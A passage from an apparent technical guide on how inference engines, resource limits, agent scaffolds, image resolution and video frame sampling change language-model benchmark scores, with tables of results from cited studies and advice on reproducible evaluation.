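The engine rarely changed how the models ranked. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models finished in the same order as with Transformers. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by a single question. This is reassuring, although most of the models' scores were far apart. The order can also change when models run on different engines. With Transformers, Llama leads the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 84.2% to 78.5%, but Llama's score with Ollama is 74.3%, which is below DeepSeek's Transformers score.

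Evaluators cannot treat any engine as correct by default. Transformers had the best average rank, but it was the sole leader in only 7 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, and its overall lead could be due to chance. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before seeing any scores.

When published scores disagree, it makes sense to compare the prompts before suspecting rounding. In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Papers using the same decoding method and generation settings had reported GSM8K scores up to 9 points apart for one such model. Zhang, Ren and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to small differences in the prompts, though they found that changing the hardware could also affect comparisons.

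### Different text, same score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that changing only the attention kernels within one engine altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses. A benchmark marks only the final answer, so different text can earn the same mark. For example, one response to the typing-speed question might add the three speeds in one step and another in two, but the extractor would find 52 in both. When marks do change, some go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the changes partly cancel out in the total score. Pape and colleagues saw answers to individual questions change even in tests where the total score stayed exactly the same.

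Probability scoring should be less sensitive, because the harness makes only one choice per question and a tiny numerical change can alter it only when two options have nearly equal scores. Text differences matter more to someone comparing two models question by question or trying to reproduce a particular failure. They can also matter for safety tests, since the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful response from the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

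### Making the output repeatable

Horace He's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The AI company Thinking Machines released code for them, including a demonstration with vLLM (Willison, 2025). Later that month, SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode, which they describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Users turn it on with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. In one test that mixed prompts of different lengths in random batches, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero if the user sets a seed for each request.

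The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster sets of attention kernels, compared with a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines' version. A ten-hour evaluation would take about thirteen and a half hours, which is a reasonable delay for a result that someone else can reproduce exactly. The slowdown is harder to justify for a public service. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang now use batch-invariant kernels, but a single request for deterministic output can slow down its entire batch, and in one test this cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36 times slower than the standard version. It proposes padding every batch to the same shape so that the engine can keep most of its fast kernels.

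Deterministic output isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, a deterministic engine that mistakenly adds a second start token will add it every time. A different GPU or software version may still give different numbers, as He warns. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and guaranteed repeatable results only on one or two GPUs.

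### What papers and providers disclose

Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services, so it is useful to know which one produced a score. They searched more than 35,000 papers from five large machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025 and, with a language model's help, identified 9,018 that ran open-weight text models. Of the 2,257 with no link to code, only 36% named the engine. Another 3,860 papers, or 43% of the 9,018, had code on GitHub that included a file listing the software it depended on. These files don't always give version numbers, so the share of papers with a fully reproducible set-up is probably below 43%.

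A provider of hosted models can change its engine, hardware, batching or model version without telling users, so the evaluator may have no way to know which were used. A router, which passes each request to one of several providers, adds uncertainty because it may translate settings, retry failed requests or switch providers partway through a benchmark. Pape and colleagues left hosted services out of their experiments because they couldn't hold these factors fixed, so their 16.6-point gap doesn't measure how much providers differ.

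They recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, all the settings and any system fingerprint, a code that some providers return to identify the current configuration. If requests go through a router, the record should also include the provider that handled each one and any retries. Fixing the seed isn't enough to make results reproducible, since the provider's system can change. An evaluator can also run the same short set of questions at the start and end of a long evaluation. A large shift in the results would suggest that something had changed, though a small one could be ordinary variation.

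### Memory limits in agent tests

Small differences in text can matter more for an agent, because a different token may become a different command, whose result goes into the next prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

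Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent 89 command-line tasks, each in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six resource limits using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limit, which shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

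Tripling the limit reduced these errors to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut the errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

The last part of that gain came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science packages, which can use up the memory before the model starts writing a solution. Others code the calculation themselves using Python's standard library. A tight memory limit therefore favours models that happen to choose the lighter approach. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

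A six-point difference is enough to reorder a leaderboard, as *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found only 5 points between the agents ranked 5th and 13th on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's interface responded more slowly when it was busy, but it didn't measure this.

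Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task a time limit of eight hours. Evaluators can now see from the version number what an update requires. If the first number changes, they need to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to re-mark the saved work, and if the third changes, old results remain valid.

Generous limits make sense when testing what an agent can do, for the same reason that high token limits do. In March 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that modest computing budgets make models look less capable at cybersecurity tasks than they are.

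Tasks can also break when the outside software they rely on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking.

### How much the scaffold matters

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three open scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They kept the task instructions and the 15-minute time limit the same and used nearly identical system prompts.

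| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000–843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |

The study is too small to show which scaffold is best. The largest difference in success rate, 8 points, amounts to only four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures also gives slightly different totals, with 17 tasks solved by MiniMax in Goose instead of 19.

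The roughly 40-fold difference in tokens is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from how the scaffolds count them. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and history to the model on every turn, so 750 seems too few to include them all. Vats and Golev list differences in token counting as one likely cause, along with faster-growing histories.

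Other comparisons disagree about how much the scaffold affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 moved from a general scaffold to one from its developer, xAI. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general assistant tasks, and according to *Mingbird* (2026), the largest difference for a single model was 28 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, the choice among three scaffolds accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

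That 0.3% matters more than it seems to, because the outcome of a single attempt varies so much. If half the attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25, and 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of √(0.003 × 0.25), or about 2.7 points between scaffolds. The same calculation gives about 8 points between models. The choice of scaffold can also matter more for one model than it does on average. Inkling, one of the three models, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with the Pi scaffold than with the other two scaffolds.

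The best scaffold may differ between models. On the harder GAIA questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although the GAIA researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the same questions, a scaffold with several cooperating agents beat a simple one for the Anthropic models, but not for the Google and OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page attributes each score to a combination of model and agent, which is clearer than crediting the model alone.

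## Image inputs: resolution, placement and prompt format

A model that accepts images converts each one into tokens, and the software around it often shrinks the image first. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked models 601 questions about small details in large photos. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% when it was sent each photo whole and 83.7% when it was sent the same photos cut into tiles. Most of that gap arose because OpenAI's default setting rejected more than a third of the whole photos at upload.

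### From an image file to tokens

In a harness, the text of a question usually contains a placeholder where the image belongs, and the harness sends the image separately. Inspect Evals' *MMMU* gives an example from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. The question asks what a building's double-tiered columns did not allow for, and ends with "<image 1>". The chat template or the provider's interface replaces this placeholder with the markers the model expects.

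The model's image processor then resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide. A vision encoder turns the patches into image tokens, which replace the placeholder among the text tokens. Image tokens count towards the context window, so a question with several large images leaves less room for the response.

Models handle large images in different ways, as Schild and de Melo (2026) explain in *Can't Find Waldo*. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to one fixed size. Some later models cut a large image into tiles and add a small copy of the whole image. Qwen's vision models keep the image near its original size and produce more tokens for larger images, up to a limit.

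### One full-HD image under five settings

Anthropic publishes the code that calculates how Claude resizes an image. Claude uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a full-HD screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs:

⌈1920/28⌉ × ⌈1080/28⌉ = 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens

The brackets mean rounding up. Newer Claude models allow 4,784 tokens and a long side of 2,576 pixels, so the screenshot keeps its full size. Older ones allow 1,568 tokens and a long side of 1,568 pixels, so the screenshot is scaled down to 1,456 by 819 pixels, the largest size that fits both limits. At that size it takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens.

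The table adds three settings calculated from OpenAI's published rules. The last column shows what happens to small print with capital letters 6 pixels tall.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Tokens | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, newer limits | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,691 | 6.0 pixels |
| Claude, older limits | 1,456 × 819 | 1,560 | 4.6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,448 | 6.0 pixels |
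| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 173 | 1.6 pixels |
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,365 × 768 | 1,105 | 4.3 pixels |

In tests on images small enough to stay whole, Claude Haiku 5.5 read about half of the printed codes when the letters were roughly 4.5 pixels tall. The older limits would therefore put this small print at the edge of what Haiku can read, and GPT-6 Astra's low setting would almost certainly make it illegible.

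Image token counts aren't comparable between companies. OpenAI multiplies GPT-6 Astra's patch count by 1.2 for billing, and bills each GPT-4o image as a base number of tokens plus a fixed number for each 512-pixel tile.

### What hosted services do to large photos

OpenAI's default `detail` setting processes images differently depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it shrinks a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo to about 1,824 by 1,368, while for GPT-6 Astra it keeps the original size, which has nearly five times as many pixels. If GPT-6 Astra scores higher on a test of fine detail, part of the improvement may come from the larger image.

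Google's Gemini models instead cap the tokens per image. Google's *Media resolution* lists caps of 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens for the four settings, with 1,120 as the default. Vohra and Xu found that a photo uses nearly all the allowed tokens whatever its size, so the token count doesn't show how much detail survived. They estimated from what Gemini 3.8 Flash could read that its default setting shrinks photos to about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side.

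A test modelled on an eye exam measured how large letters had to be for models to read them. Each image showed a random five-character code in one of ten letter sizes, on a plain grey background between 1,024 and 8,000 pixels wide. On the smallest background, letters 6 pixels tall were enough for every model to read at least half the codes. On the largest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12.0 pixels tall to read half the codes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13.2 pixels.

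Claude's two sets of limits allowed a cleaner test because the model and files could stay the same. The newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels along each side of the largest images. If shrinking alone caused the difference, the smallest readable letters would be 1.74 times as tall under the older limits. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On images half as wide, both ratios were about 1.55, so shrinking alone explains those results less well.

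The photo questions came from three public benchmarks. Vohra and Xu sent each photo in three ways: whole, as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles, and in a two-step process in which the model first specified the region to zoom in on.

| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
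| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |

Sol trails Sonnet by almost 22 points with whole photos but is level with it when the photos are split into tiles. OpenAI's interface rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing, and it returned errors for 215 of the 601 whole photos. Vohra and Xu counted these as wrong answers. Sol scored 79.0% on the 386 photos the interface accepted. Counting the errors as wrong reflects the results a customer would get by uploading photos without checking their size, but the errors don't measure how well Sol interprets images.

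Tiling also helped on the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think a small object is easier to recognise when it fills more of the image. Because tiling can raise scores even when it restores no lost detail, a harness that tiles photos for one model should tile them for the others.

### When resolution matters and when it doesn't

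*Native Visual Understanding* (2025) sorts benchmarks by how much they depend on resolution. DocVQA, ChartQA and OCRBench, which test how well models read documents, charts and text, are in the sensitive group. Tests of general scene understanding and most diagram questions are in the less sensitive group.

Several experiments found that resolution had little effect on accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30 generated images, each with a large digit and a coloured shape. Raising the cap on image tokens from 256 to 2,048 increased the average prompt from 294 to 1,407 tokens, and accuracy was 100% throughout. This is unsurprising because the shapes were so large, and the book warns against applying the result to documents or charts. In *ReadBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash read pages of text about equally well at resolutions from 72 to 300 pixels per inch. *Vision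 Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on counting questions about altered versions of familiar things. Tripling the image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%, apparently because the models answered from memory instead of counting.

The effect of resolution can also depend on the question format. *VisTW* (2025) tested models on images from Taiwan at sizes from one-eighth to four times the original. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but scores for free-form answers rose until the images were about half their original size, then levelled off. The flat multiple-choice scores could mean that the small images contained enough detail, or that the models didn't need the images to answer.

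Very small images may reduce accuracy less in models with a fixed input size. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell to 8.68% at 64 by 64 pixels, while Llama-3.2-11B's declined more gradually. Llama's processor enlarges every image to its standard size, whereas Qwen's variable-size method can represent a tiny image with very few tokens.

Enlarging an image or padding it with white space can change a model's answer, even though neither adds information. Schild and de Melo took 1,000 questions from five benchmarks and gave ten models versions of each image at 1.5 to 6 times the original size, some enlarged and some padded. They measured the share of each model's originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the sizes. Pixtral-12B kept 89% when they enlarged the image but only 52% when they padded it in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B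 kept 68% with enlargement and 84% with the same padding.

Llama-3.2-11B got about half the original questions wrong, but it got only 11.4% of the 1,000 questions wrong on every version. Schild and de Melo conclude that few errors come from a real inability to reason. This is probably an overstatement, because getting at least one of many versions right is an easy standard, much like pass@k. A model that guessed at random on each of five versions of a yes-or-no question would get at least one right 97% of the time. The experiment shows that the model's answers are unstable, but not that it could reliably solve those questions.

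### How the toolkits differ

lm-eval has only limited support for images. EleutherAI describes it as a prototype, with two backends and the MMMU task, and recommends lmms-eval for anything broader. lmms-eval began as a copy of lm-eval's code and now handles images, video and audio. According to lmms-eval's *lmms eval 0.6*, each request contains a list of media, a text prompt and the generation settings. The code for each model then has to combine the media and the text.

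VLMEvalKit, from the OpenCompass project, generates written answers for every model and has no probability scoring. Its pixel limits for older Qwen vision models differ greatly from those in Qwen's own demo, as OpenCompass' *Quickstart* shows:

| Setting | VLMEvalKit | Qwen's demo |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 1,280 × 28 × 28 pixels | 256 × 28 × 28 pixels |
| Maximum size | 16,384 × 28 × 28 pixels | 1,280 × 28 × 28 pixels |

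VLMEvalKit's minimum image size equals the demo's maximum, so almost every image ends up a different size in the two set-ups. The demo shrinks a full-HD screenshot to about 70% of its width, while VLMEvalKit leaves it nearly unchanged. A 640-by-480 picture stays the same size in the demo, but VLMEvalKit enlarges it to about 1.8 times its width. OpenCompass reports that its limits help on tasks such as document understanding, but acknowledges that they have no practical basis. Anyone trying to reproduce a published Qwen score needs to know which limits the developers used.

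Prompts can differ between models within one VLMEvalKit run. By default, every model gets the benchmark's template, but a developer can override it with a prompt function for a particular model. Qwen2-VL and InternVL both have extensive custom prompts. This is reasonable if a model needs a certain format, but developers who tune their prompts for each benchmark may gain an advantage over those who don't. Partly for this reason, OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit* doesn't guarantee that the toolkit will reproduce the scores in benchmark papers.

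Software versions are harder to standardise for vision models than for text models. OpenCompass recommends Transformers 4.33.0 for the first Qwen vision models and 5.2.0 or later for Qwen3.5, so no single installation suits both. OpenCompass also warns that saving long responses in Excel files can cut them off, because a cell holds at most 32,767 characters. This would remove an answer at the end of a response.

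MedVision's *Release v1.1.1* lists two such faults in a toolkit for medical images. The code for some models reported the wrong image size and pixel scale, so runs on non-square images had to be repeated. The toolkit also passed lmms-eval's blank-line separator to vLLM as a stop string for every model, which left InternVL3-38B with no readable answers.

### Where the image goes

Anthropic's *Vision* recommends putting images before the text, though it adds that Claude still does well with images after or between passages of text. It gives no measurements. One plausible reason is that most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the model can use the image while processing the question only if the image comes first.

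Moving a single image to the front of the prompt is simple. But when a question refers to "<image 1>" in its text and "<image 2>" in one of the options, the harness has to keep each label matched to its picture. lm-eval's `interleave` option keeps images in place within the text, and its `max_images` option limits their number, according to the source code of Oumi, a platform that builds on lm-eval.

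MMMU questions can have up to seven images. vLLM's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct*, a record of an lm-eval run, lists a score of 51.2% for the model on MMMU's validation questions with `max_images` set to 2. The model may therefore not have received all the images for some questions. Rerunning the evaluation with `max_images` set to 7 would show whether this lowered the score.

The position of the content within an image can also affect accuracy. When Schild and de Melo placed the original picture on a larger white canvas, models generally did better with it in the centre than in the top-left corner. LLaVA-1.5 kept 67% of its correct answers in the centre position and 59% in the corner. A harness that pads images to a square should therefore pad them the same way for every model.

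### Running the test without the images

A simple check on an image benchmark is to run it again without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four leading models and six image and video benchmarks. They left the questions unchanged and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

The table shows results for three of the models on MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and MicroVQA (a test on microscope images). The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models could answer without the image.

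| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

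Gemini 3 Pro scores highest with the images and lowest without them. On MMMU-Pro, adding the images raises its score by 36 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 18, a larger difference than the one between their ordinary scores. Asadi and colleagues state that the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case they tested. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

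A model that scores well without images may still be able to interpret them, but the benchmark's total is a poor measure of that ability, because the model can get many of the points from the wording, general knowledge, patterns in the options, or questions that appeared in its training data. In one extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

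They propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each of the three benchmarks they cleaned, but some of those questions surely needed the image, because if three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 58% of the time. The cleaning also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The models' ranking changed on two of the benchmarks, but on MMMU-Pro the two models that swapped places ended up only about five questions apart.

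Reporting scores with and without images is simpler and keeps all the questions. The prompt for the run without images needs careful wording, though, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Such a prompt can understate how much a model gets from the text alone.

A harness that fails to attach its images may produce fluent answers and a believable score instead of an error. When Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, the models confidently described the pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions typical of benchmark runs, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Comparing the provider's reported input tokens with the expected number would reveal missing images. For example, a full-HD image should add 2,691 tokens to a request to a newer Claude model.

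### The same pixels or each model's recommended processing?

The case for giving every model the same pixels is that score differences then reflect the models rather than the upload rules. With default settings, Sol loses to Sonnet on large photos mainly because of rejected files, and GPT-6 Astra gets several times as many pixels as GPT-5.4. Anyone comparing how well models interpret images should remove such differences.

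But identical files don't guarantee identical inputs, because each service applies its own limits after the upload. The opposite effects of enlargement on Pixtral and Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that a common size can also suit one model better than another. And if the evaluator shrinks every image to suit the most restrictive service, all the models may lose details needed to answer the questions. The best argument for recommended processing is that customers use the whole service, including its image handling, so a model that can take in a full 12-megapixel photo has a real advantage over one that can't.

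Recommended processing is better for a leaderboard that helps people choose a product. The evaluator should send the original files, use the detail level each company recommends for the task, and report rejected images separately from wrong answers. To compare the models themselves, a second run can use images small enough for every service to accept without shrinking. At 1,024 by 768 pixels, all seven models in the eye exam could read very small letters. Cropping a large photo to the relevant part at that size, instead of shrinking the whole photo, would preserve the detail, but the models would no longer have to find the relevant part themselves.

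## Video and audio inputs: frames, sampling rates and transcripts

Most models that accept video receive it as a series of still images, so the harness has to select which frames to show. *ProbFaS* (Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on Video-MME, a set of 2,700 questions about 900 videos. The model scored 56.3% with 8 frames per video and 72.1% with up to 768. In speech recognition, measured error rates depend heavily on how the harness compares a transcript with the correct one. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) scored the same transcripts in 52 languages with three programs and got average error rates of 35.7%, 39.6% and 43.4%.

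### From a video to a set of frames

A harness can sample a fixed number of frames, spread evenly over the video, or sample at a fixed rate, such as two frames per second. With a fixed number, the gap between frames grows with the length of the video. If the harness takes 32 frames from a ten-minute video, they are 600/32 = 18.75 seconds apart. A two-second event at a random time then has a 2/18.75, or 11%, chance of appearing in a frame. In an hour-long video, the gap is 112.5 seconds and the chance is 1.8%.

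Sampling two frames per second would catch every two-second event, but an hour of video would need 7,200 frames. Harnesses therefore set a maximum number of frames, and any video long enough to reach it gets that number instead of two per second. At that rate, a video reaches a maximum of 96 frames after 48 seconds and a maximum of 768 after 6 minutes and 24 seconds. Two papers can therefore both report "2 frames per second" when an hour-long video was sampled every 37.5 seconds in one and every 4.7 seconds in the other.

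The harness also resizes the frames, under the same kind of pixel limits as still images. It can then pass them to the model as a video or as a list of separate images. If it passes a video, the model's software gives each frame a position in time. A list keeps the order of the frames but not the time between them, unless the harness writes a timestamp beside each image. Without timestamps, a model given a list can hardly answer a question about what happens at 8:44. The harness may also add subtitles as text or, for models that can process sound, the audio track.

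### When more frames help

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in lmms-eval with greedy decoding. Besides Video-MME, they used LongVideoBench, whose videos last up to an hour, and MLVU, which includes some longer than two hours. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores with evenly spaced frames.

| Frames | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MLVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.3% | 55.1% | 55.2% |
| 16 | 60.2% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
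| 32 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| 64 | 67.0% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| 128 | 69.1% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| 256 | 70.6% | 65.7% | 75.8% |
| 2 per second, up to 768 | 72.1% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Adding frames never lowered the Video-MME score, but the gains eventually shrank. Going from 16 to 32 frames added 4.2 points, and going from 128 to 256 added 1.5.

Other models stop improving earlier. *POINTS-Long* (2026) describes general models as levelling off at around 64 frames and attributes this to their limited context and training data. In *VideoMemBench* (2026), a test of conversations about videos, all 13 models did better with 64 frames than with 16, but Qwen3-VL-32B gained 6.2 points while Keye-VL-1.5-8B gained only 2.1.

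More frames can also lower a score. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced *Video-MME-v2*, a harder successor to Video-MME with 3,200 questions and eight options for each. They tested several models with both 64 and 512 frames. The table shows average accuracy for five Qwen3.5 models, all in thinking mode.

| Model size | 64 frames | 512 frames | 64 frames, subtitles | 512 frames, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
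| 397B | 39.3% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 55.9% |
| 122B | 33.0% | 30.6% | 45.1% | 43.4% |
| 35B | 32.6% | 28.5% | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| 27B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| 9B | 28.9% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 44.5% |

Without subtitles, the 122B model leads the 9B model by 4 points at 64 frames and trails it by 6 at 512. Fu and colleagues cite the 397B model's gain as evidence that more frames can significantly improve performance. But two of the five models got worse, possibly because the frames and the response share the context window, so 512 frames leave less room for reasoning. Counting the responses that ran out of space would test this.

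The same leaderboard gave 50 frames per video to GPT-5 and one frame per second to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 620 frames for a video of average length. Gemini scored 56.8% without sound and GPT-5 scored 44.7%. These scores fairly describe how each model did with the input it got, but they are poor evidence about which one understands video better.

### Giving every model the same frames

Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, gave four small models the same frames, sampled at two per second with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 96. For three of the models, the table compares published scores with scores from this common setting on MVBench, a test whose clips average about 16 seconds.

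| Model | Frames in the published test | Published score | Common setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 16 | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2 per second, up to 768 | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Ovis2-2B | up to 12 | 64.9% | 65.8% |

Ovis2 was last in the published results, 5 points behind InternVL3. In the common setting, the three models are too close to rank, since each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Brkic and colleagues think InternVL3 lost points because two frames per second is too few for fast actions in short clips. At that rate, any clip under eight seconds would get fewer than the 16 frames it had before.

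They chose a maximum of 96 frames because SmolVLM2, the fourth model, couldn't process more. This kind of limit lowers the scores of models that can process more frames, though here the effect was small. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 60.9% on Video-MME with the 96-frame maximum and peaked at about 62% with 256. Its score then dipped slightly at 600 frames, which could easily be chance.

### Many small frames or a few large ones

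Halving the width and height of a frame cuts its tokens to a quarter, so the same number of tokens can cover four times as many frames. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to use about 5,760 image tokens per video in *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency*. The accuracy figures below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, and the gaps and chances are for a ten-minute video.

| Frames | Width and height | Tokens per frame | Gap | Chance of showing a two-second event | Video-MME | MLVU |
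|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | full | 360 | 37.5 s | 5% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| 64 | half | 90 | 9.4 s | 21% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| 256 | quarter | about 22 | 2.3 s | 85% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Small frames gave the highest scores on average, and Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with several other models. VideoLLaMA3-7B was an exception on Video-MME, where it scored 46.8%, 64.4% and 50.0% in the three settings. Such a large jump in one setting is hard to reconcile with the model's other results, which rise steadily.

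The best setting also depends on the type of question. At quarter size, letters 6 pixels tall shrink to 1.5 pixels, which no model is likely to read. On questions about text and the attributes of objects, 64 half-size frames scored higher than 256 quarter-size ones, but they did worse on the other questions. The setting that scores higher overall therefore depends partly on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains.

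Adding full-size frames to a video input can lower accuracy if the frames are poorly chosen. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B 128 small frames and then added eight evenly spaced full-size ones. On 206 MLVU questions that ask how many times an action happens, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 29.1%. Perhaps the model counted some actions twice, once in the small frames and once in the full-size ones. Choosing eight full-size frames that were relevant to the question and different from one another raised accuracy to 53.4%.

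Video benchmarks have the same answer-extraction problems as text ones. VideoLLaMA3-7B gave 31–38% of its MLVU answers in the form "A.", but the benchmark's code expected "A)". Accepting both forms raised its scores by 16 to 17 points, more than any change of frames did on MLVU. Video-MME's official scoring code also leaves unreadable responses out of the total, according to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026). This makes little difference for the Qwen2.5-VL models in that paper, which gave readable answers to almost every question, but it could inflate the score of a model that often fails to answer.

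### Choosing frames to suit the question

Evenly spaced frames ignore what the question asks. Zhang and colleagues' ProbFaS method uses the question to choose frames in four steps:

1. A small image-text model scores one frame per second for how well it matches the question.
2. The model under test looks at 64 of those frames, one at a time, and judges whether each would help to answer the question.
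3. A statistical model uses these judgements to correct the scores of all the other frames.
4. The program picks frames that score well and are spread out in time.

With 32 frames chosen this way, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.9% on Video-MME, 69.2% on LongVideoBench and 77.2% on MLVU. The last two scores are higher than the same model's scores with up to 768 evenly spaced frames. With only the single frame it judged most helpful, the model scored 60.1% on Video-MME, about the same as with 16 evenly spaced frames. With no image at all, it scored 42.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The gains were largest on questions about one or a few moments and smallest on counting and summarising, which need the whole video.

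Some frame selection methods score lower than even spacing. One of the fourteen rival methods, A.I.R., scored 64.1% on Video-MME with 128 frames, 5 points below evenly spaced frames. Brkic and colleagues tried two methods that select varied or important frames without using the question. Both lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's Video-MME score by about 3 points, and the runs took around 21 hours instead of 5.

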